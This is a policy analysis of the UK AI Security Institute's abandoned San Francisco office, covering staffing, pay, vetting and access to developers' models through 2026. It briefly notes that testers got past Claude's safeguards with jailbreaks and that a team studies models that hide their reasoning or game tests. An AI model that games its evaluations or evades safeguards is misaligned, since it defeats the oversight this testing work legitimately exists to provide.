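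The institute could have staffed the office with civil servants sent from London or with locally engaged staff, who work for a government's overseas office on the terms usual in that country. Sending civil servants would not have brought in anyone who refused to leave California. The mention of market rates suggests that the institute meant to hire most of the team locally.

### Whether the institute advertised the jobs

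Five weeks after Ian Hogarth promised San Francisco jobs in the AI Security Institute's progress report, the AI Safety Institute (2024) advertised London-based jobs for research scientists and engineers, with a closing date of 23 August.

There is no known advert for a San Francisco post from then or since. In 2026 the institute was recruiting a director (AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*), a head of research (AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*) and people to attack models' safeguards (AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* (2026)), all in London.

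The AI Security Institute could have recruited in San Francisco even though no advert has been found. Civil service adverts often disappear when they close, as a note in the institute's *Research Engineer, AISI* warns applicants. The institute also has a team that approaches candidates directly, and since 2024 it has had permission to fill some posts without open competition. But a copy of the June 2024 London advert survives on a European university jobs site, and a San Francisco advert would probably have left copies too. Nobody is known to have taken a job with the institute in San Francisco either.

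### Pay in London

The institute pays its London researchers more than ordinary civil servants by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary, which appears to follow normal civil service grades. The allowance is ordinary pay, but the institute makes pension contributions only on the base salary, at 28.97%.

The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), a job advert that closed in June 2026, lists the pay levels below. The pension column is calculated as 28.97% of base salary.

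| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 | £10,762 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £12,803 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £16,814 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £20,721 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £20,721 |

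The top of this scale is not typical. The advertised post was on a team that studies whether models hide their reasoning or game their tests, and the institute expected to fill it at Level 4, or perhaps Level 5 for an exceptional candidate.

The undated research engineer advert has the same total salaries for Levels 4 to 6, but its base salaries are about 4% lower. If it is the older of the two, the institute raised base pay and cut the allowance by the same amount, so researchers got a slightly better pension but no increase in total salary. The advert lists a pension contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the whole salary. The same rate on base salary alone would give about £12,300, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.

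### Hiring without open competition

The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces the rule that British civil servants are normally hired through fair and open competition. This process can be too slow for AI researchers. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that they are used to starting a job about a week after applying.

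The law lets the Commission make exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. In 2024 the institute asked for help, and the two bodies piloted "class approvals", in which the Commission agrees in advance to the type of role and the method of selection. The institute can then appoint several people without seeking approval for each one. It must still put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews and report the appointments, and the Commission publishes the more senior or highly paid ones. The Commission was satisfied enough with the pilot to expand it and offer the method to other organisations.

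The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom the institute appointed in this way, in a list covering April to September 2025. Pay Band 2 is normally a director's grade in a government department, but the list also includes people who are only paid at that level, which is probably why several software engineers are on it. All 15 had temporary appointments of 24 months.

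No job title on the list mentions San Francisco. But the list doesn't give locations, leaves out people whose names are confidential, and begins more than six months after the summer the office was due to open.

The 24-month appointments are a point in favour of the San Francisco plan. Someone with a working partner and children in school may be willing to work for the British government for two years, but not to move the family across the Atlantic for a job that may then end. An office near home would have made a short appointment much easier to accept. Staff can't work for the London office from California, because the June 2026 advert requires three days a week in person.

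### Visas and security vetting

The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance by having Commonwealth citizenship or permission to live in Britain indefinitely. An American without such a status could therefore apply to be an engineer but not a policy analyst.

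The offer has not covered every technical job, however. According to the undated research engineer advert, DSIT could not sponsor visas for that campaign, and Americans were not on the list of eligible nationalities. An American who wanted to move to London could therefore have been rejected under these rules, a problem that an office in California would have avoided.

Security vetting is a separate hurdle. Every recruit goes through the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a set of pre-employment checks that includes a criminal record check. Above it are three levels of national security vetting:

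- **Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC)**, for people who work close to public figures, at sensitive sites or with information useful to terrorists.
- **Security Check (SC)**, for regular access to material classified as secret.
- **Developed Vetting (DV)**, for regular access to top secret material.

Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) and Security Check (SC) clearance usually require two years of UK residence, and Developed Vetting (DV) usually requires ten. The institute strongly prefers recruits who are eligible for CTC, even when a post does not require it. Some research posts require higher clearance. The *Research Scientist* advert for a team working on "strategic awareness" requires SC and a willingness to go through DV.

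The residence rule is a particular problem for a Californian office, because staff there would never build up the years they need for SC. An American who moves to London may qualify after two years, but a 24-month appointment would end around then unless the institute extended it.

Vetting also limits what uncleared staff can contribute. A specialist quoted in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* said that experts who haven't lived in the UK for long may be unable to share their technical knowledge in classified settings. A researcher in San Francisco might find, for example, that a model gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous microbe. Cleared colleagues in London may know from intelligence which steps hostile groups are stuck on, but they cannot tell the researcher, so the researcher can't test the model on those steps.

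The San Francisco team could still have done plenty of useful work. Writing test software, breaking safeguards and studying how models reason often require no access to state secrets, and contracts, rather than vetting, govern access to a company's confidential information. But the team would have depended on London for the most sensitive weapons and hacking work.

### What ten researchers would cost

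A rough calculation shows how much the location would have mattered to the budget. It covers ten researchers for one year and makes these assumptions:

- The London researchers are all in the middle of Level 5, on £110,000. The institute pays the pension contribution in the table above, plus national insurance, a payroll tax, at 15% of salary above £5,000.
- The San Francisco researchers cost an extra 25% of salary in payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement contributions.
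- A pound is worth $1.34, roughly the rate in the New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in May 2026.
- The institute's annual budget is £66 million, the figure Mint gives.
- Rent, computing, travel and recruitment are left out.

The calculation uses three salaries for San Francisco. The lowest is the $100,000 from Reuters. The middle one, $300,000, is an assumption about what an experienced researcher might accept. The highest, $500,000, is an attempt to match pay at a frontier developer. The New York Times article reports that many of the institute's staff gave up "multimillion-dollar" packages at AI companies, but not whether those sums were for one year or several, or how much was in shares. A package worth $2 million over four years would come to $500,000 a year.

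| Team of ten | Salary per person | Cost per person with employer's costs | Cost of the team | Share of annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, Level 5 | £110,000 | £142,600 | £1.43 million | 2.2% |
| San Francisco, lowest | $100,000 (£74,600) | £93,300 | £0.93 million | 1.4% |
| San Francisco, middle | $300,000 (£223,900) | £279,900 | £2.80 million | 4.2% |
| San Francisco, highest | $500,000 (£373,100) | £466,400 | £4.66 million | 7.1% |

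The Reuters figure of $100,000 makes San Francisco cheaper than London, which suggests it is too low for the experienced people the plan was meant to attract. It is about £75,000, the top of the institute's Level 3. An office and regular flights to London might add $30,000 a person, or about £220,000 for the team. Even with those costs, the institute could have afforded the middle case.

If $2 million is one year's pay at a developer, ten researchers at that rate would cost about £18.7 million, more than a quarter of the budget. Salary is also only part of what developers offer. According to the New York Times article, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, so early employees with shares may have made far more than any government could pay.

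In the middle case, a researcher in San Francisco would have earned $300,000, twice as much as a Level 5 colleague in London doing the same work and well above the £162,500 maximum advertised for the institute's director. Ministers and the Treasury would have had to defend that, and some London staff would presumably have asked to move. The American partner, which wanted some of the same recruits, might also have objected. The team's pay and employer's costs would have come to $3.75 million a year, over a third of the roughly $10 million that, according to the Associated Press, the US institute receives.

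### Did the institute need to be in California to recruit?

The institute has roughly tripled its technical staff since May 2024 without the San Francisco office. Its hires include at least one American, Xander Davies, who leads the red team. According to the New York Times article, Davies went to Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

Some Americans with good prospects in San Francisco will choose London, as Davies did, but he was 25 when the article came out. The office would have mattered more to people with families and ten years' experience at a developer, and his choice is weak evidence of what they would do.

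The figures on where staff come from don't settle it either. The New York Times article describes roughly 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, but gives no breakdown. The institute's adverts mention former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but all three companies have staff in London, so these recruits may already have been living there. The number of staff who were living in the United States when they applied would be much more useful, but the institute does not seem to have published it.

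To improve recruitment, the institute raised pay with an allowance, sped up hiring and offered visas. These measures help people who would consider London but were put off by the salary or the bureaucracy. The growth that followed suggests there were many such people, so the case for a Californian office was weaker than it looked in May 2024. Opening one for a few senior researchers with rare experience would still have been reasonable if the institute could name people who had refused to move.

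### Departures

The institute does not appear to publish how many staff leave or how many of them join AI companies. The visible staff changes are mostly among its leaders. By November 2026 its careers page listed Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director. It did not specify where they had gone or whether they had left the institute altogether.

Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remained as vice-chair and was due to start a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, in the Bay Area. None of these changes suggests a move to industry.

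In a better-known move, Matt Clifford, who organised the Bletchley summit and later advised the government on AI, joined Anthropic in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, reported that he then resigned as chair of ARIA, a government research funding agency, and that MPs wanted to know how officials had cleared the conflict of interest. His case shows that developers hire people who have advised the British government on AI, but he was not on the institute's staff.

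Even a full list of leavers would need careful reading. Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", and people on 24-month appointments may leave only because their appointments have ended. A researcher who does good work at the institute for two years and then joins OpenAI may still have been worth hiring. Whether the prospect of that job affects a tester's judgement is a separate question.

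A San Francisco office could well have lost staff faster than the London office does. Its researchers would have met developers' engineers regularly and could have joined one of those companies without moving house. The office was designed for people who would not leave the Bay Area, and they would also have been the easiest for the companies to hire away.

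## Access to developers from London, 2024 to mid-2026

The institute tested an unreleased model from Anthropic, a San Francisco company, within about a month of announcing its office in the city. Before Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, the institute examined a near-final version and shared its results with the US institute. Politico had reported that spring that Anthropic was not giving the institute models before release, so either the company had changed its practice or the report was incomplete. The San Francisco office could not have caused any change, because the institute had barely begun to plan it.

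The access may have been shallow, though. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argues that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had granted any. Anthropic also said that its methods for getting a model to answer without refusing were internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its models' safety protections down or off. The post's argument relies on what Anthropic left out of a document, which is weak evidence, but outsiders often have nothing better. The post warns that users get far more time with a model than testers do, and may find dangerous abilities that the testers missed.

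### The joint tests of late 2024

On 29 August 2024, the day Reuters reported that ministers might scrap the San Francisco office, the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements would give it access to the companies' major new models before and after release. Within four months the UK and US institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

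The two institutes ran separate tests, helped each other with method and interpretation, and gave the developer their initial findings before release. The technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) leaves out safeguards, probably because OpenAI had supplied an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public one.

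The British team relied more on unpublished tests than the American team did. Of its 47 hacking challenges, 32 were privately developed, so a developer was less likely to have trained its model on them. All 40 of the American challenges came from public competitions. Both teams got past Sonnet's safeguards using publicly known jailbreaks, and the British team also used private ones. The British team did not publish its biology findings on either model.

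The scores below come from two NIST summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The "best other" columns give the highest score among the older models the testers used for comparison.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
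| UK: "apprentice" hacking challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. On the American hacking challenges, Sonnet solved 13 out of 40 and the best older model solved 14. o1's score on the British challenges is uncertain because the summary gives 36% and the technical report gives 46%. Sonnet had scored 36% a month earlier, so someone may have copied that number into the summary by mistake.

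It is also unclear how long the testers had, because the two institutes describe their access to both models only as "limited". They admit that more time and money would have led to firmer conclusions, and that users would probably find better ways to use the models and, in Sonnet's case, to get past its safeguards. They warn that the results cover only a few kinds of risk, apply only to the versions tested, and do not show whether a model is safe to release.

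The o1 test is the best argument for having had someone in San Francisco. In an agent test, the testers' software turns the model's output into a command, runs it and sends the result back to the model. The early version of o1 often got the format wrong or misused its tools, which could make it fail a hacking challenge it could otherwise have solved. Staff adjusted the prompts and added ways to recover from errors. They then ran the full set of tests, found more faults and ran everything again. They warned that a version better at using tools might still score higher.

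A British engineer in San Francisco could have asked OpenAI about such a fault and tried the answer the same afternoon. For an engineer in London, eight hours ahead, each question could easily have taken a day. If the institute had two weeks, losing five days would have mattered a good deal.

However, the US institute already had staff in the city. If some of them were working on o1, they could have asked OpenAI questions during the day and sent London the answers by the next morning. The Americans could also call on experts from the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and two other agencies, which a small British office could not have offered. A British office would mainly have helped with tests that the British ran alone, or if the partnership had weakened.

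Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that METR, a non-profit evaluator based in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco, also assessed the upgraded Sonnet. The model's testers thus included one Bay Area organisation and two government bodies with headquarters thousands of miles away. It is impossible to tell from this whether METR learned more by being close.

### Two meetings in San Francisco

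In November 2024 the institute's staff did go to San Francisco, for two meetings in the same week.

The first, on 20 and 21 November, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members were nine countries and the European Union. The US departments of Commerce and State hosted it. It took place at the Golden Gate Club in San Francisco's Presidio (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). Developers attended as well as officials, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about the need for safety testing.

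The network also presented its first joint test, led by the British, American and Singaporean institutes. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET*, it covered the general knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its use of several languages, and its tendency to make things up when working from a given text. The test showed that small differences in method could change the results. Meta had already published the model for anyone to download, so the institutes could practise working together without depending on a company's trust.

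The second meeting was a conference that the institute held on 21 and 22 November with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. It was meant to help the 16 companies that had promised at the Seoul summit in May to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. These documents define at what level risks would be intolerable and how a company will stay below it.

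The official accounts of this conference were written before it took place, so they describe a plan. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024) gave its length as a day and a half, which suggests it started when the American meeting was nearly over. The AI Security Institute's call for papers, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), gave the location as the "San Francisco Bay Area" without naming a venue, and described an invitation-only event with about 100 expected attendees.

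The institute mainly wanted the event to draw company employees who were working on the frameworks, including technical staff, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a follow-up request listed more than 40 other organisations with invited researchers, including Stanford, Berkeley, METR, the US institute and the EU's AI Office. A day and a half in one place could therefore serve much of the permanent office's purpose, since the institute had invited people from the companies, the American partner and the local research community, the groups it had given as reasons for the office.

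The call for papers also included questions about what access to models outsiders were getting and what information companies should share only with governments. But a company's engineer is unlikely to answer such questions frankly in front of competitors. A conference is more useful for agreeing on general standards or making contacts than for learning that a particular model is behaving oddly.

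The institute planned to send few of its own people to the San Francisco conference, and in late September it had not yet decided whom. It could have sent several people at almost no cost if a team had already been living in the city, so this is weak evidence that it had no team there. However, *UK to lead international discussion on AI safety in San Francisco*, an article in the Scottish political magazine Holyrood, reported that the institute had opened an office in the city earlier that year. The government's release about the conference doesn't mention an office.

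### What visits cost

British officials and ministers made several other trips to San Francisco that autumn. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, went from 22 to 26 October, with a stop in Seattle, and again from 18 to 20 December, according to DSIT's list of ministers' travel (DSIT, 2025). The first trip cost £12,879 for Kyle alone. The entry for the second lists only £488 for accommodation and other expenses, so it probably leaves out the flight.

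Kyle met both of the city's leading developers on each visit, judging by the dates in DSIT's (2025) published list of meetings. In October he met OpenAI with Google, Meta, Apple and the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the next day he met Anthropic with Nvidia and the University of California, Berkeley. He met OpenAI and Anthropic again on 20 December. The stated subjects were investment, regulation, Britain's position on AI and the American technology industry. Safety testing is not among them, but such entries are short and it may well have come up.

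The institute's director, Oliver Ilott, was in San Francisco from 17 to 23 November, when both meetings there took place. DSIT's (2025) list of senior officials' expenses gives no purpose or total cost for his trip. It has a complete entry for another official, who flew to San Francisco in October for three days of talks with Google at a cost of £6,342, including a business-class flight.

In the middle case of the earlier calculation, a researcher living in San Francisco would have cost about £280,000 a year. The same money would have paid for roughly 44 trips like the Google one, or 132 days including travel, while a resident works about 220 days a year. Visits were therefore much cheaper if the institute needed somebody there for a few weeks a year, and more expensive if it needed somebody there most of the time. Economy flights would make visits cheaper, but the visitor's London salary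 would have to be added.

Visitors from London also have to know when to travel. A director can plan a trip around a conference months ahead, but a company may change a launch date with a few days' notice. Someone living in San Francisco could walk to the company's office that afternoon, although a tester may only need a video call.

Meetings with ministers continued in 2025. Kyle held 15 with American technology companies or their representatives between January and March, according to Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025), whose headline gives the critics' view of them. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) drew on documents showing that Anthropic had asked to meet Kyle and the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer. In one meeting Kyle explained why he had renamed the institute. Anthropic evidently saw reasons to talk to the British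 government whether or not the government had testers in San Francisco, but talking to a minister about energy or summits does not replace access to a model.

### The agreements with three developers

In 2025 this contact led to memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three memoranda cover more than testing.

| Developer | Date | Work with the institute | Other subjects |
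|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 February 2025 | Research on AI capabilities and security risks | AI in public services and science |
| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | Sharing technical information about capabilities and security risks | Data centres, AI in public services and business |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Joint safety research, with shared models, data and ideas | Scientific tools and an automated laboratory, under a related agreement with the government |

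The government announced the Anthropic agreement on the day it renamed the institute. The memorandum gave official backing to work the two sides were already doing together, such as the Sonnet tests. The OpenAI agreement also built on earlier work, but it provided for a new programme for sharing technical information.

Of the three agreements, the one with Google DeepMind describes the research in the most detail. It covers ways to monitor a model's reasoning and the effects of AI on people's emotional wellbeing and the economy. The company's London head office may help explain why it agreed to the closest research partnership, since joint projects are easier when both teams can meet every week. But this was also the last of the three agreements, and the institute was larger and better known by then.

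None of the three gives the institute a right to test a model. The published terms set no minimum number of days, do not specify which version the developer must provide, and contain no penalty for refusing. They also commit the government to very little and do not oblige it to buy the companies' products.

They could still make refusal less likely. An employee who wants to help the institute can point to a document that the company's leaders have approved, and a company that refuses may embarrass itself in front of ministers whose support it wants for other projects. However, combining testing with investment gives ministers a reason not to complain when access is poor, because they may not want to upset a company that is about to build a data centre in Britain.

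Senior people negotiated these agreements through visits and calls, so the institute did not need a San Francisco office to sign them. An office might have been more useful afterwards, because sharing technical information takes regular conversations between people who understand it, and most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers were still in California. Someone who met them often would have known what information to request.

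### The developers come to London

While Britain's plan for a San Francisco office stalled, OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring in London. In July 2025 the government said OpenAI had more than 100 staff in London, two years after the company opened its office there. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research centre outside the United States. In April Anthropic announced plans for a London office with room for about 800 people, around four times its staff in the city at the time.

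The companies had good commercial reasons to expand in London. Google DeepMind and the universities had made the city a place to find AI researchers, and Britain has many banks and other large customers. There is no evidence that either company expanded to be near the institute, but the institute's staff could now meet people from all three developers without leaving London.

How much the developers' London offices helped depends on who works there. A salesperson can't help a tester fix a broken model, and a policy specialist may know little about the next one. An engineer who trains models or builds safeguards could answer in minutes questions that would otherwise wait until morning in California, so OpenAI's choice of London for research matters more than the total number of desks. However, the senior people who decide when to release a model remained mostly in California, where a San Francisco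 office would have reached them.

The new London offices also gradually weakened the case for an office in San Francisco. In May 2024, a San Francisco office would have put the institute in contact with many engineers it could not easily meet in Britain. By the spring of 2026, it would have added fewer such contacts for the same rent.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company offered it to a limited group of organisations, mainly so that they could repair their own systems first. The institute could have tested the public versions of most earlier models as a customer after launch, but it needed Anthropic's permission to test this one even after the announcement.

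The institute got that permission, and news reports described it as the only government body outside the United States with access. It published its findings on 13 April, six days after the announcement. The joint reports on Sonnet and o1, which covered more subjects, had appeared four weeks and 13 days after those models' respective releases. Even the institute's lightest tests normally take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, so it had probably received Mythos Preview before the announcement.

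The institute reported that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and finished 22 steps on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

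Anthropic also gained from this. It had just said publicly that its model was too dangerous to release, which some people would have taken for advertising, and a government body's results made the claim more believable. The institute was useful to Anthropic because it had good tests and a reputation for using them competently, both developed in London. This probably explains the institute's special position better than where its staff lived. Because the results helped Anthropic, the case is a poor guide to what would happen if a company expected embarrassing ones.

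The institute got access to Mythos Preview, one of the most closely guarded models in the industry, without a confirmed office in San Francisco. This is only one model, from a company that had worked with the institute for nearly two years, but it shows that distance was not an absolute barrier. By 2026, supporters of the office needed a better argument than that developers would not share models with London. The institute's access was still not secure, because it depended on Anthropic's permission.

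An office could still have been useful. The institute may have received Mythos Preview a week before the announcement, when a team in San Francisco could have got it a month before. Its testers may have missed a remark about strange behaviour in training that would have led them to run a different test. Such losses would not appear in a published report, and the institute itself might not know about them.

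The institute could partly answer this by publishing how long its testers waited for replies from each developer. If Google DeepMind regularly replied within hours and the California developers took days, the case for an office would be stronger than it appears from the published record. It would be harder to measure what people in San Francisco might have told a colleague they saw every week. The institute could at least ask its staff who previously worked at OpenAI or Anthropic how often they learned something important that way.

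## Autumn 2026: the White House request to withhold models from British testers

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, which had tested the model's predecessor in April. Anthropic wrote that only a set of American organisations could use the new model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic promoted the model as its most advanced for biology and cybersecurity, both central to the institute's work.

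The Financial Times broke the story on 9 September. At first the decision appeared to be Anthropic's own, and Ruberry (2026) reported it that way for the news site Semafor in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. According to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the Financial Times article, some British officials already suspected that Anthropic was acting on a request from Washington but could not confirm it.

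The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, only the week before, ahead of its public release. In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the withheld model. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes Burnham as replying that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the lack of access that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported. The letter was probably his reply to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee. On 7 September, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) had complained that the institute took almost two months to respond to a request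 for a meeting, but he had not asked about Mythos 5.1.

De Zoete also argued that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represented jumps in ability across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is a fair point about capabilities, since a test of Astra gives some idea of what the best models can do, but it is less reassuring about safeguards, which differ between companies.

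### The request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Its two unnamed sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior Trump administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relayed Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House.

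The American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is partly reasonable, because a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software will find them in American government systems too, and whoever gets it first can repair or exploit them. But Britain runs much of the same software, and the two countries' institutes had tested models together in 2024. Another joint test might have served the same purpose without making the British wait.

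The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of Astra a few weeks earlier. Perhaps the Americans had already finished testing Astra and the policy only determined who tested first, or perhaps the policy was newer than the official suggested.

Even a rule that only required American testers to go first could do a lot of damage. If a developer finished a model four weeks before launch and the American review took three weeks, the institute would have one week, barely enough for its lightest automated tests. The developer would then have almost no time to fix any problems the institute found.

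The US government could review most of the leading models first. In May it had announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### What officials confirmed

An anonymous British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. The British government said publicly that the institute was still working closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic. That statement, quoted in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, neither confirms nor denies the request.

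The institute had publicly acknowledged lacking access to only one model, Mythos 5.1, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. ITPro's Ross Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals by Anthropic within a month. The other reports name only Mythos 5.1, so Kelly may have counted the same refusal twice.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Reuters asked Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment and got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the Telegraph was right, American companies could again share unreleased models with the institute without going against their own government.

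Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it is probably not how long the testers went without models. Nobody has published the dates on which the White House made the request and withdrew it. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 would give 40 days, assuming the institute eventually received the model, which the October reports do not confirm.

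On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This was the first official statement that testing of the newest models was under way. Argon is a Google model, and the reports about the request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of Argon did not show that those two companies were sharing their models again. Google had announced Argon on 30 September without a date for public release and was taking part in the American government's voluntary process for early access, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026).

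When reporters asked Narayan about access, he said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models "as a consequence of the conversations we've had". He evidently thought there had been an issue to resolve, but did not say what it was or whom the government had talked to.

### Why good relations with the companies were not enough

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the American government can put pressure on them even if they have a good relationship with the institute. It had already gone further than a request in June 2026, when it temporarily banned foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after officials learned of a way around their safeguards. Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. One speaker in a House of Lords exchange on 16 June said President Trump had given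 the company less than 90 minutes to act.

After that, a White House request probably did not need legal force to work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Minval Politika, and a company in that position has good reason to avoid a fight with Washington. The British government had much less to threaten Anthropic with.

The institute's reputation with Anthropic did not secure its access either. In the same Lords exchange, a minister said that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. Three months later, the institute could not get access to the next version.

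### What staff in San Francisco could have changed

An office in San Francisco might have given the British government earlier warning. Eight days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, some officials in London were still guessing why Anthropic had withheld it. A tester who regularly met the company's engineers might have heard in August that they were preparing the model for American organisations only. However, a company discussing a sensitive matter with the White House will probably tell only a few of its engineers and ask them to keep quiet.

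The British government already knew that it might lose access to the newest models. The June ban had shown that this could happen, and the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk. But the government seems not to have known that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold back this particular model. If it had known, Burnham could have raised the matter when he met Trump in New York on 22 September. He may have done so anyway, since it is not known when his officials learned of the request.

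The office would not have helped the British reach the officials who made the request, because the National Cyber Director works in Washington. It would have been more useful for talking to the US institute's testers, if any still worked in San Francisco. Those testers might have known when the American review would finish, and the British could have prepared their tests for that week. The US testers might even have let a British colleague join the review, if their superiors in Washington agreed.

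An office could also have helped with an appeal. Anthropic said it wanted to extend access to international partners, so its aim was roughly the same as the institute's. People who knew both sides could have worked out a narrower proposal, perhaps a test on American premises with the US government seeing the results first, though the White House would still have decided whether to accept it. Narayan's remark about conversations suggests that the British government had people who could make its case without an office in San Francisco.

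British staff in San Francisco could not have prevented the request or told Anthropic to ignore it. A stricter order like the June ban would have covered them even on American soil, because that ban depended on nationality and included foreigners who worked for American AI companies. An American whom the institute hired locally might have escaped such a ban, but the US government could easily have objected to an employee of a foreign government having the model.

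The episode therefore weakens the claim that a nearby office would have secured access. In 2024 the obstacle seemed to be the companies' reluctance, which personal contact might have reduced, but in September 2026 Anthropic apparently had no objection of its own to British testing.

### Work that depends less on early access

Narayan said of the episode that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". One response would be to rely on it less. The minister in the Lords said in June that the government was putting £1.6 billion into British AI, £500 million of it directly into companies and the rest into hardware. This investment seems unlikely to produce a British rival soon, given that Anthropic's market value was approaching $1 trillion by September.

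Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute change its work to helping British companies that test and check AI systems for paying customers. It could turn Inspect, its free testing software, into the industry's standard tool, and help define what a tester must be able to do before checking AI in critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which accredits testing and certification bodies, could then certify the firms that qualify. A government estimate put the industry's possible value at nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 if the government took the right measures, though such estimates deserve some suspicion. The institute would not need access to models before their launch to do this work.

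They also want more research on problems that the companies have neglected. One is verification, or ways to check what an AI developer or another country claims about its systems. Another is how to identify AI agents and trace what they have done. The institute might be a more acceptable judge of such methods than an American or Chinese body, because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers.

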